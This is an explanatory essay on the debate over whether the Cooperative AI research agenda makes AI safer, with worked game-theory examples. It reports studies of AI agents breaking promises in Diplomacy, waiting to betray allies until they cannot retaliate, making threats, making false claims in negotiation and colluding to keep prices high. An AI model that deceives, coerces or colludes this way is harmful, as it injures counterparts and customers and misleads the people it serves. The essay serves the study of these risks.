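# The debate over whether Thore Graepel's Cooperative AI agenda makes AI safer on balance

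## What is the Cooperative AI agenda, and what would it mean for it to improve safety?

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research that tries to help agents, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its founding paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, appeared in December 2020. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, wrote it with seven researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. The paper asked AI researchers to treat cooperation as a goal in its own right, alongside established ones such as safety and fairness.

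People concerned with AI safety disagree about whether the programme makes AI less dangerous on balance. An agent that has a good model of its counterpart can use it to find a fair deal or to tell a convincing lie. AI agents that work well together may do so at the expense of everyone else, and reliable cooperation between them may encourage companies to deploy them sooner.

Graepel came to the subject from multi-agent learning, the study of systems that learn alongside other learning systems. He also worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. After working in biotechnology, he returned to Google DeepMind, where he leads a team on "post-AGI futures", the period after AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. He joined the board of the field's main charity in October 2025, as Norman and Hammond (2025) announced in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. They report that he regards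 cooperative social skills among artificial agents as fundamental. He has said little under his own name about the agenda's risks, and the replies to critics have come from the authors jointly and from the charity.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), Graepel's most recent joint work, written with Dafoe, Leibo and eleven others, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. In one, many AI agents divide up their work and come to act as a single body, such as a fully automated corporation, with abilities that no member has alone. The report leaves open how people could steer such groups. So the people who set out the agenda also treat cooperation between machines as a possible source of very great power, which is a good part of what worries their critics.

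The charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), started in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web page from GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe led, credits the 2020 paper with bringing about the foundation. CAIF funds research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. Five of the paper's eight authors are its trustees or advisers.

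### What the agenda proposes

Dafoe and colleagues want AI researchers to develop machine agents that can cooperate, tools that help people cooperate (such as translation software), and a better scientific understanding of cooperation. They argued that, as of 2020, the field had put too much effort into zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent trained on them has no opportunity to learn cooperation. A rough count of citations, which sorted papers by keyword, supported this criticism. About 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine-learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent of those in economics papers.

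Pure conflict also makes up a small share of possible situations. If two players have two options each, and each ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players share at least some interest. This count doesn't measure how often each kind of game occurs in real life, and on that question the paper offers only a belief that pure conflict is rare.

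The paper sorts the skills an agent needs into four groups and illustrates them with self-driving cars.

Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, often by working out what they know and want. For example, when a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone, it has to judge whether the pedestrian knows the car is there.

Communication requires a shared language and a way to overcome mistrust. For example, a car that detects debris on the road should be able to warn the cars behind it immediately, and cars of different brands must exchange a lot of information before they can safely drive in a close convoy.

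Commitment is the ability to bind oneself credibly. Suppose car A needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Car B would let it in only if A will keep moving and not stay in B's lane. If A cannot commit to this, B keeps the gap closed.

Institutions are the rules and structures around the agents, from informal norms to courts. On the road, an institution might be a well-designed congestion charge, or a navigation app that spreads out traffic so that drivers in general arrive sooner, while giving each driver a reason to keep using it.

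The same four headings apply to much larger problems. In a pandemic, governments may agree in advance to share medical supplies and then come under heavy pressure to break the agreement, which is a commitment problem with millions of lives at stake. Together, the four skills make up an agent's cooperative competence. A competent agent may still be unwilling to cooperate, so a separate term, cooperative propensity, describes how far it actually tends to do so.

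Graepel also co-wrote the shorter statement that brought the idea to a wide scientific audience, a May 2021 comment in *Nature* titled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". His co-authors were Dafoe, Bachrach and Larson, joined by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the comment argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If that claim is false, the agenda has much less to contribute.

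### Why faithful agents can still fail their owners

Most work on AI safety concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what its owner intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem because the human's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which several parties' wishes count and none of them is in charge. It takes the agents' preferences as given and studies how they can achieve better outcomes for one another.

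The horizontal problem is hardest in mixed-motive situations, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two delivery companies might share a loading bay, each with an AI agent that schedules its vans. Each agent can cooperate by keeping to its booked slots, or defect by sending its vans early to grab the bay. The first number in each cell is the payoff to company A, and the second is the payoff to company B.

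| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent cooperates, A's agent earns its company 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B's agent defects, A's agent earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns A more either way, and since the table is symmetrical, the same holds for B. So both agents send their vans early, the bay jams, and each company gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

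Both agents worked as intended, each interpreting its owner's goals correctly and pursuing them as well as it could, given what the other might do. More alignment work on either agent would not change the result. This is the basic argument that a world of well-aligned AI systems could still turn out badly.

Several of the skills on the agenda's list would change the result, though talk alone would not, since each agent could promise to keep to its slots and then profit by breaking the promise. But suppose A's agent can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, B's agent does. B's agent then gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, so it cooperates. An institution can also bring about cooperation by imposing a fine of more than 2 for jumping the queue, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other side does.

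Repetition can also help. Let *p* be the chance, after each day, that the two companies will meet at the bay again, and suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating every day has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting today brings 5 now and 1 on each later day, for an expected payoff of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. So agents have a reason to cooperate if they are likely enough to deal with each other again. Agents that meet once in a large anonymous market lack that reason, unless their later partners can learn how they behaved.

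### From better cooperation to lower risk

An agenda can solve real problems and still do little for safety. In a review of the *Nature* comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher giving a personal view, described three ways the agenda might lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. AI systems that cooperate well with any kind of agent should get into fewer conflicts and failed negotiations. Systems that cooperate well with humans should be easier to align. Systems that help other parties cooperate could reduce dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war and engineered disease.

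Shah thought the world would be better, in expectation, if all of this came about, and was most confident that it would help with other dangers. Shah's doubts were about the method. The *Nature* article favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Shah suggested that it might work better to train a large language model first and then adjust it with human judgements of what counts as cooperative. AI has largely gone that way since. Genewein and colleagues describe today's standard recipe as pretraining on large bodies of human-made data, followed by several stages of fine-tuning. Research on cooperation in small games may therefore apply less directly to present systems than its sponsors expected in 2020.

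Shah's list covers only the benefits. Judging the agenda on balance requires a standard that also counts the harms, and Dafoe has helped to write one. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which has Dafoe among its five authors, proposes that governments and funders consider the order in which technologies arrive. They may do well to delay technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that reduce it, much as public money has brought forward low-emission energy. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as the same authors acknowledge in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, where they also mention considering the name "differential progress". Differential progress extends the idea beyond technology to research and institutions. It means advancing what reduces risk faster than what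 increases it, compared with what would have happened anyway.

Both halves of the definition matter. Suppose a research grant brings forward by two years both AI agents that can keep promises and AI agents that can make credible threats. The field has progressed, but the balance between protection and danger may not have changed. If the grant instead advances only the promise-keeping, but a company would have built the same thing by the same date anyway, the grant has changed nothing.

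CAIF has accepted this standard for its own grants. It says it wants to advance skills that raise welfare across a wide range of settings relative to dual-use skills, which serve harmful ends as well as good ones. Whether the agenda can meet the standard depends on three tests.

One test is whether cooperative skill can be separated from harmful skill. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" concedes that the two are closely related, and the loading bay example shows how closely. Company A's agent used a binding commitment to reach the outcome worth 3 to each side. It could use the same device to commit to cooperating only if B's agent cooperates *and* company B then pays A 1.5 of its gains. B's agent can refuse and get 1, or accept and keep 1.5, so it accepts and company A gets 4.5. The total is still 6, so joint welfare is unchanged, but A has used a threat to take most of the benefit. If researchers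 cannot teach agents to use commitments honestly without also teaching them to make such threats, the agenda advances both skills.

Another test is whether successful cooperation harms outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues define the problem of cooperation for a given set of agents, and much depends on who is in that set. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two suspects questioned separately "cooperate" by keeping silent, and the public loses. If the delivery companies in the table were instead two sellers, and "cooperate" meant "keep the price high", their customers would pay for the 3 that each earns. The Cooperative AI Foundation now describes its mission, in a 2026 job advertisement titled *Chief Executive Officer*, as to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", which allows for less cooperation as well as more.

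The remaining test is whether the research changes what would have happened anyway. CAIF asks nearly the same question about the projects it considers: "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" The claim in *Nature* that cooperative intelligence will not emerge as a by-product implies that the answer for the field as a whole is no, but that claim was a forecast, and companies that sell AI agents have an obvious interest in agents that can deal with one another. In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind and three other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). In its call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the foundation now makes a more modest claim. It accepts that market forces will deal with some of the problems and asks applicants for work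 that commercial interests are unlikely to do.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that early research could keep AI agents from settling into a bad set of shared vocabularies, norms and protocols. Cooperation relies on these, and they are hard to change once many parties have adopted them. This argument holds even if the skills would have arrived without the research. But early research could also make a world full of AI agents arrive sooner, the kind of world whose dangers Andrew Critch and David Krueger examined in their 2020 research agenda.

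The tests interact, so a bad result on one does not by itself show that the agenda makes AI less safe. If companies are going to build agents that can make binding threats regardless of what academics do, then research that teaches the same skill adds little danger, and it may do more good than harm by showing how to defend against those threats. The worst case for the agenda is that researchers develop a harmful skill because it looked like cooperation, when nobody else was about to develop it.

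## Can AI be taught to cooperate without also being taught to coerce?

Company A could use a binding commitment either to end the jam at the loading bay or to take half of its rival's gains. Taking the gains would be coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from another party through threats or force. In 2020 they raised the risk of coercion as an objection to their own agenda, and found it in all four skills they wanted AI researchers to develop.

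### How each skill serves both purposes

An agent that understands its counterpart well enough to find a fair deal can also identify what the counterpart most wants to avoid losing, and therefore which threats would do the most harm.

Deeper understanding can even undo cooperation between agents that mean each other no harm. Suppose two agents know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Both defect in the tenth round because there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. If both foresee this, cooperating in the ninth round can't win cooperation in the tenth, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument works only if each agent knows that the other knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on for ten levels. Agents that reason less deeply can keep cooperating. Dafoe and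 colleagues cite a similar pattern in people, who in some experiments gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

To communicate, parties with different interests must be able to send messages the other side will believe and to tell honest messages from false ones, but a liar needs both abilities too. Commitment makes threats credible in the same way it makes promises credible. Even knowledge of how to design good institutions can help a ruler secure obedience or a small group turn an institution to its own ends.

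Researchers can't simply teach AI to cooperate without teaching it to coerce, because cooperation often depends on punishment. Parties to a contract trust each other partly because each has accepted a penalty for breaking it. Most people also accept that a parent may restrain a child who runs towards a road. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, argues that social norms among AI agents likewise cannot function if no agent can punish those who break them. The foundation concludes that essentially every ability to influence others is dual-use. A misaligned AI system with strong abilities of this kind would be much more dangerous than one without them, so the foundation advises great care in advancing them while alignment remains unsolved.

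The way agents learn adds to the difficulty. Dafoe and colleagues regard competition between groups as one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, and it suits machine training because the opponents keep improving. But agents that learn to work together to beat a rival team may well also learn to coerce.

### What happens when both sides can commit

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one agent can make a binding commitment to cooperate only if the other does, both payoffs rise from 1 to 3. The same kind of commitment has a different effect when two agents have to divide something.

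Suppose two equally placed agents, A and B, have 10 units to share and get nothing if they fail to agree. With no commitments, they might settle on 5 each. If A binds itself in advance to refuse anything less than 8, B can accept 2 or get nothing, so it accepts 2. But B may be able to make the same commitment. If both do, no division can satisfy them, and both get 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

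| | B stays flexible | B refuses less than 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A refuses less than 8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent wants to commit if the other hasn't, and to stay flexible if the other has. If neither can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.6. Committing then earns 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 on average, and staying flexible earns 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4, which is also 3.2. Both agents commit 36 per cent of the time, and the deal fails. Each agent expects 3.2, when it would have had 5 if nobody had invented the device.

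Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the contest where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do so, they crash. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned of "commitment races", in which AI systems or their owners hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do. Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, eleven months before the Cooperative AI paper appeared. Making the systems more transparent to one another might not stop such a race. It would help each side notice a dangerous commitment in the making, but also give each side more reason to make one, because a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

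Clifton also considered how research on preventing conflict could backfire. Suppose a threatener demands 5 units from a target, and if the threatener carries out the threat, it loses 2 and the target loses 10. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A target that understands this can refuse safely, at least if the two will never meet again. But if the threatener can reliably commit to carrying out the threat, the target has to choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in. Research that makes commitments more credible could therefore make threats more effective and more common. Clifton also worried that people would apply idealised models of rationality naively, as some critics believe strategists did during the Cold War.

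AI agents already show some of this behaviour. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents built on recent language models negotiate a meeting time for their users, and told one agent in each pair to use threats to get its way. The threatening agent often got the time it wanted. But it also tended to hold out when its counterpart offered a compromise, so the talks often ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides.

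### Would widespread skill be good on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues answered the objection with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", a conjecture that large gains in cooperative skill tend to improve overall welfare if many parties share them. They gave three arguments for it.

One argument for the agenda is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect. If nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct gains will plausibly exceed the side effects. But the definition doesn't establish the size of either, and a small gain to a few parties can come with a large loss to many others. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" accepts that the balance will depend on the circumstances and leaves the question open.

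"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also argues that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. If two chess players both train hard, neither gains much on the other, and the same may hold for agents that both become better at making threats. The paper considers this argument strongest for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive abilities, it relies on deterrence to offset the gains, and says that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them treat each other with more restraint.

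The division of 10 units shows where this argument fails. If both agents become equally good at haggling, they still split the units 5 and 5, and the gains cancel. But if both gain the power to commit, the average payoff falls from 5 to 3.2. This loss appears only when both have the commitment device. When one agent has it, the device just moves 3 units from one side to the other, which is the harmless-looking kind of coercion that should cancel best. As for deterrence, the decades without nuclear war are a single run of history, and so are weak evidence about a disaster that might be rare and enormous.

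Dafoe and colleagues also appeal to long-term history, in which larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, parasitic ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and states. This is fair evidence that large groups win, but weaker evidence that everyone gains, because the losers drop out of the record. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that competition between groups drove these transitions, so coercion may have grown along with cooperation.

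The argument also depends heavily on many parties sharing the skill. An agent that gets a commitment device before its rivals takes 8 and leaves 2. A research field can publish its results openly, but it has little control over who has the computers, data and legal backing to apply those results first.

### Skills that may favour cooperation

If researchers could find skills that help cooperation much more than coercion, they could work on only those. Dafoe and colleagues suggested several candidates.

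One possible approach is cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. A listener can ignore messages that keep leaving it worse off, so the channel should survive only if it benefits both sides. But this depends on the listener noticing that it is worse off. In tests where one agent had to win another's approval for a flawed proposal, Smith and colleagues found that the approving agent usually recognised threats and set them aside, but that false claims often changed its decision. Tools that check what an agent says may therefore be more promising than talk alone. They include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what a machine has observed.

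They also suggest concentrating on multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, which take effect only when every party agrees. A contract solves the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as a one-sided commitment does, because both sides want to sign. An agent can't use a contract to demand 8 units out of 10, because the other agent won't sign. This is the most promising item on the list, but the boundary between multilateral and one-sided commitments is easy to cross. Several one-sided commitments can add up to a joint one, as in the compact under which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states do the same. Engineers who build the parts for such a compact have also built one-sided conditional commitments, which threats require.

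Human law limits coercion by enforcing only some commitments. Courts enforce contracts, but as Clifton notes, the law does not usually let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Dafoe and colleagues are interested in cryptographic contracts and secure hardware partly because these can bind agents without a central authority. But without a court to reject threats, these tools could enforce them too, unless someone designs them not to.

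Clifton's agenda describes two techniques aimed at the danger. An agent could make a "careful commitment", binding itself to carry out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular fair split. In the example, both agents do better with any split that gives each more than 3.2 units than with the gamble on who commits first. If the agents use the same standard of fairness, they will name the same split and nobody will carry out a threat. If their standards differ, the deal can still fail, so Clifton suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure rather than a single offer.

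The other technique, which Clifton took from earlier work by Tobias Baumann, is the surrogate goal. The target of a threat lets an AI representative bargain on its behalf and gives it a goal the target doesn't share, such as preserving a meaningless file. If the file is slightly easier to attack than the things the target values, a rational threatener will threaten the file. The representative may still give in, which leaves the target no better off. But if bargaining fails and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing. This protects people against the worst result of coercion without giving anyone a new way to threaten. It works only if the threatener believes the representative really has this goal, so even this defence requires some ability to make credible commitments.

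### Agents that break their word

Graepel, Bachrach and McKee, who helped write the 2020 paper, also helped run an early experiment on whether punishment can keep artificial agents honest. The experiment used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need one another's help to advance. They negotiate and then all move at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

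In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let them make agreements about the next turn. In one version, two agents could make a peace pact, under which neither would enter the other's territory. In another, they could agree on exact moves, and each agent simulated the possible outcomes of different contracts to find one that benefited both sides. When agreements were binding, agents that could make peace pacts won up to 56 per cent more often than non-communicating agents, and agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often.

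The researchers then let agents break their agreements. Those that did so whenever it looked profitable won two to three times as often as those that kept their word. The team tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with a cheat for the rest of the game. Others, the "sanctioning agents", went further and chose moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, the cheats won less often than the sanctioning agents.

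An agent that delayed cheating did better. It broke its word only when it had enough to gain and the other players had become too weak to retaliate, and the researchers tuned both thresholds over tens of thousands of games against six sanctioning agents. The best version honoured 99.8 per cent of its peace pacts. In the games where it cheated, it waited until turn 82 on average, out of about 101, and it won 53 per cent of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7 per cent more often than the other agents.

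Punishment produced almost complete honesty in an agent that had no preference for honesty. This is encouraging for agents of roughly equal power, but less so for an AI system much stronger than those it deals with, because this agent turned on the others once they could no longer hurt it. Punishing also sets back the agent that does it, which gives each agent a reason to stop, and a population of sanctioning agents was only nearly stable. Diplomacy players also compete for a single victory, so two allies who keep their agreements may just be better at defeating the other five players.

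The sanctioning agent is a good example of dual use. After a betrayal, it prefers that the other player do badly and will give up some of its own prospects to make that happen. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They regard it as a possible cause of catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The sanctioning agent differs from a spiteful agent in the ordinary sense only in that the other player must cheat first.

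Other systems have played Diplomacy by negotiating in ordinary language. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, played at a human level after extensive training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success more to strategy than to communication. The paper also tested general-purpose language models with no special training for the game, using another model to check whether each promise matched the moves that followed. The four models it tracked broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises over eight games each. They usually kept promises to stay neutral, but broke most promises to support an ally or join an attack.

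Some of these failures were probably blunders, because the count included failures to act and the models often gave orders that the game rejected. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, these models often betrayed their allies though nobody had trained them to, so it is too late to keep AI from learning to break promises by avoiding research on cooperation.

### Steering the research

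The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for grant proposals, tells applicants to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. The cheating Diplomacy agent shows why this distinction matters. It could betray its partners at any time but almost never did, so measuring only its ability to betray or only how often it did so would be misleading.

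In a personal post, *Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner*, a member of the foundation's staff recalls thinking that the list of cooperative skills sounded dangerous on first reading. The staff member still believes that the same skills are useful for deception, manipulation and extortion, but argues that the field should study them as they emerge, largely from other people's work, and try to steer their development.

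In the 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Sammy Martin and Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at the foundation, argued that the foundation should aim for differential progress. They said it would need a rigorous way to define and measure cooperative intelligence to know whether it was succeeding, and they presented early work towards one.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) defines cooperative intelligence, for example in its *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024), as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many kinds of partner and in many settings. By this definition, an agent that extorts 8 units out of 10 shows no cooperative intelligence, however skilfully it does so. The definition makes the aim clear, but researchers still have to train or test specific skills, such as making commitments, and an agent can use these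 to cooperate or to coerce.

CAIF's grant criteria leave open the possibility that cooperative skills cannot be separated from coercive ones. The foundation asks for studies of how far researchers can develop beneficial skills ahead of harmful ones, and says it is particularly likely to fund measures that distinguish desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive ability in AI systems and model the risks at different levels of it. It also lists a grant of £74,344 to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who is studying whether examples of a goal such as spite in a model's training data make the model more likely to acquire that goal in later training.

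Hatz also co-wrote *Inter-Agent Influence*, which contains some of the best evidence so far that developers can restrain coercion without giving up cooperation. In the approval tests, some models made threats nearly every time the researchers told them to, but Anthropic's Claude models almost never did. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the model that most often offered a compromise in the scheduling talks. These results show how the models tend to behave, but are little guide to what they could do if someone retrained them. And when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to deceive, it did make false claims and seldom admitted them afterwards.

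The foundation has also looked for ways to keep competitions from encouraging harmful behavior. Researchers often find good strategies for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma by holding a tournament and rewarding the top-ranked entries. In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld points out that this rewards spite. Suppose a player could secretly lower its opponent's score by 100 points without affecting its own. This wouldn't help a player that cares only about its own score, but it could help one that cares about its rank, because the opponent may fall below it in the table.

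Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each entry plays only against the other group but is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent. The drawback is that each strategy meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score less reliable. Outsiders could also restore the incentive for spite by combining the two tables. Oesterheld guesses that the problem has been minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to harm an opponent without losing much oneself, and expects it to matter more in richer games. The proposal is modest, but it answers a question that Dafoe and colleagues left open, whether agents can learn from competition without learning to harm their competitors.

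CAIF has no such recipe for the field as a whole. In the course unit *Back-fire Risks*, it tells students that the question of what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". Researchers now have to choose safety measures for dangers that have not yet appeared, which CAIF compares to the way people could hardly have known how much seat belts would matter before the first car accidents. It advises considering the risks at each decision about what to study or publish, asking safety-minded colleagues before going ahead, and leaning towards caution, because nobody can take back a published result. The unit ends with an exercise in which students look back through the course's papers for any that might have been risky to write.

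## When is cooperation between AI systems itself the harm?

Coercion hurts one of the parties to a deal. Dafoe and colleagues also considered harm to people outside the deal, since agents may cooperate well with each other and leave everyone else worse off.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes two ways that cooperation can itself cause harm. In exclusion, a group's cooperation hurts people outside it. Criminals, for example, can use the reputation systems of dark-web markets to find partners they can trust, and a more united country may be more dangerous to its rivals. In collusion, cooperation undermines competition that benefits others, as when students share answers in an exam or firms agree on their prices. Competition makes people work harder, reveals what they know and moves resources to where they do the most good, so societies forbid many kinds of cooperation that would undermine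 it.

### What a cartel costs

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 2 a unit, and customers buy 10 − *p* units in total at a price of *p*. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price falls to 2, and customers buy 8 units. Those customers would have paid between 2 and almost 10 a unit, so they gain an average of 4 on each unit, or 32 in total, which economists call the consumer surplus. If the sellers instead agree to charge 6, the price that maximizes their combined profit, customers buy only 4 units.

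| | Sellers compete (price 2) | Sellers collude (price 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 8 | 4 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 16 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

The customers lose 24. The sellers collect 16 of that, and no one gets the other 8, because customers no longer buy four units that they valued at more than the cost of making them. The customers therefore lose one and a half times what the sellers gain by cooperating, whereas Dafoe and colleagues hoped that the direct gains from cooperation would usually exceed the side effects on outsiders.

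Their hypothesis concerns skills that many parties share, so suppose the customers could organise too. They would gain 24 if the price returned to 2, and the sellers would lose 16, so both sides would accept a deal in which the customers jointly pay the sellers 20 to charge 2. The total would return to 32, but the customers would keep only 12 of it, down from all 32 under competition. Thousands of shoppers are also much harder to organise than two sellers.

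The sellers' agreement is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 8 a day by charging 6. A seller that charges slightly less earns nearly the whole 16 for one day, after which the price falls to 2 and neither earns anything. As at the loading bay, a seller can expect to earn at least as much by keeping the agreement if the chance of meeting again after each day is at least one half. With ten sellers, each would earn only 1.6 a day, and that chance would have to be at least 0.9.

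Repeated dealings can hold a cartel together, especially one with few members. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds that collusion is easier when members can see what the others do, when they can punish cheats, and when new competitors find it hard to enter the market.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published the best-known demonstration that software can reach this outcome by itself. Two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products using Q-learning, a method in which each program estimates from experience how much profit a price will eventually bring, given the prices both sellers charged recently. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each unit cost 1, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47,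 and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit available from full collusion.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program may just not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano's team therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The economists counted this as collusion because cartels similarly punish members who undercut the agreed price.

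Critics doubt that the result would carry over to real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn and that a competitor could easily exploit them. The result also depends on the learning method and the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB was the main exception, and two UCB programs kept the price close to the maximum.

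Economists also disagree about what counts as collusion. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) that two pricing strategies can lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither contains a threat and neither seller has a reason to switch. A test that looks for punishment would miss this case, while one that looks only at prices would catch it but would also catch sellers whose prices were high merely because they had learned badly.

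Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. They reported in a 2020 working paper that profit margins rose by 9 per cent at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which the economists took as a sign that the programs had needed time to learn.

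If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. But it doesn't show that the programs had learned to punish one another. Software that matches every price cut within minutes makes cutting prices pointless, which could raise margins without any learning. The estimates also depend on correct guesses about which stations used the software.

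### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained, and companies have begun to use them for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one firm over 300 periods, in the same kind of market that Calvano's team had used. Each copy saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to earn as much profit as possible in the long run, and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a machine. The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the aim was profit, and the second added that lower prices usually increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first produced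 profits close to a monopolist's.

Some of the notes expressed a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the experiment, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose a price again. Its prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

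Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. They also asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered no. A seller who asked the same question could therefore be reassured and overcharge customers without meaning to.

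Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and they found that prices depend heavily on how a company sets up the model. Agents that read the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high, even when the cheaper seller took every customer. Other agents worked from a summary of past results and, once every 25 periods, chose a set of prices and the odds of charging each. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who checked only the model and its prompt would miss this difference in setup.

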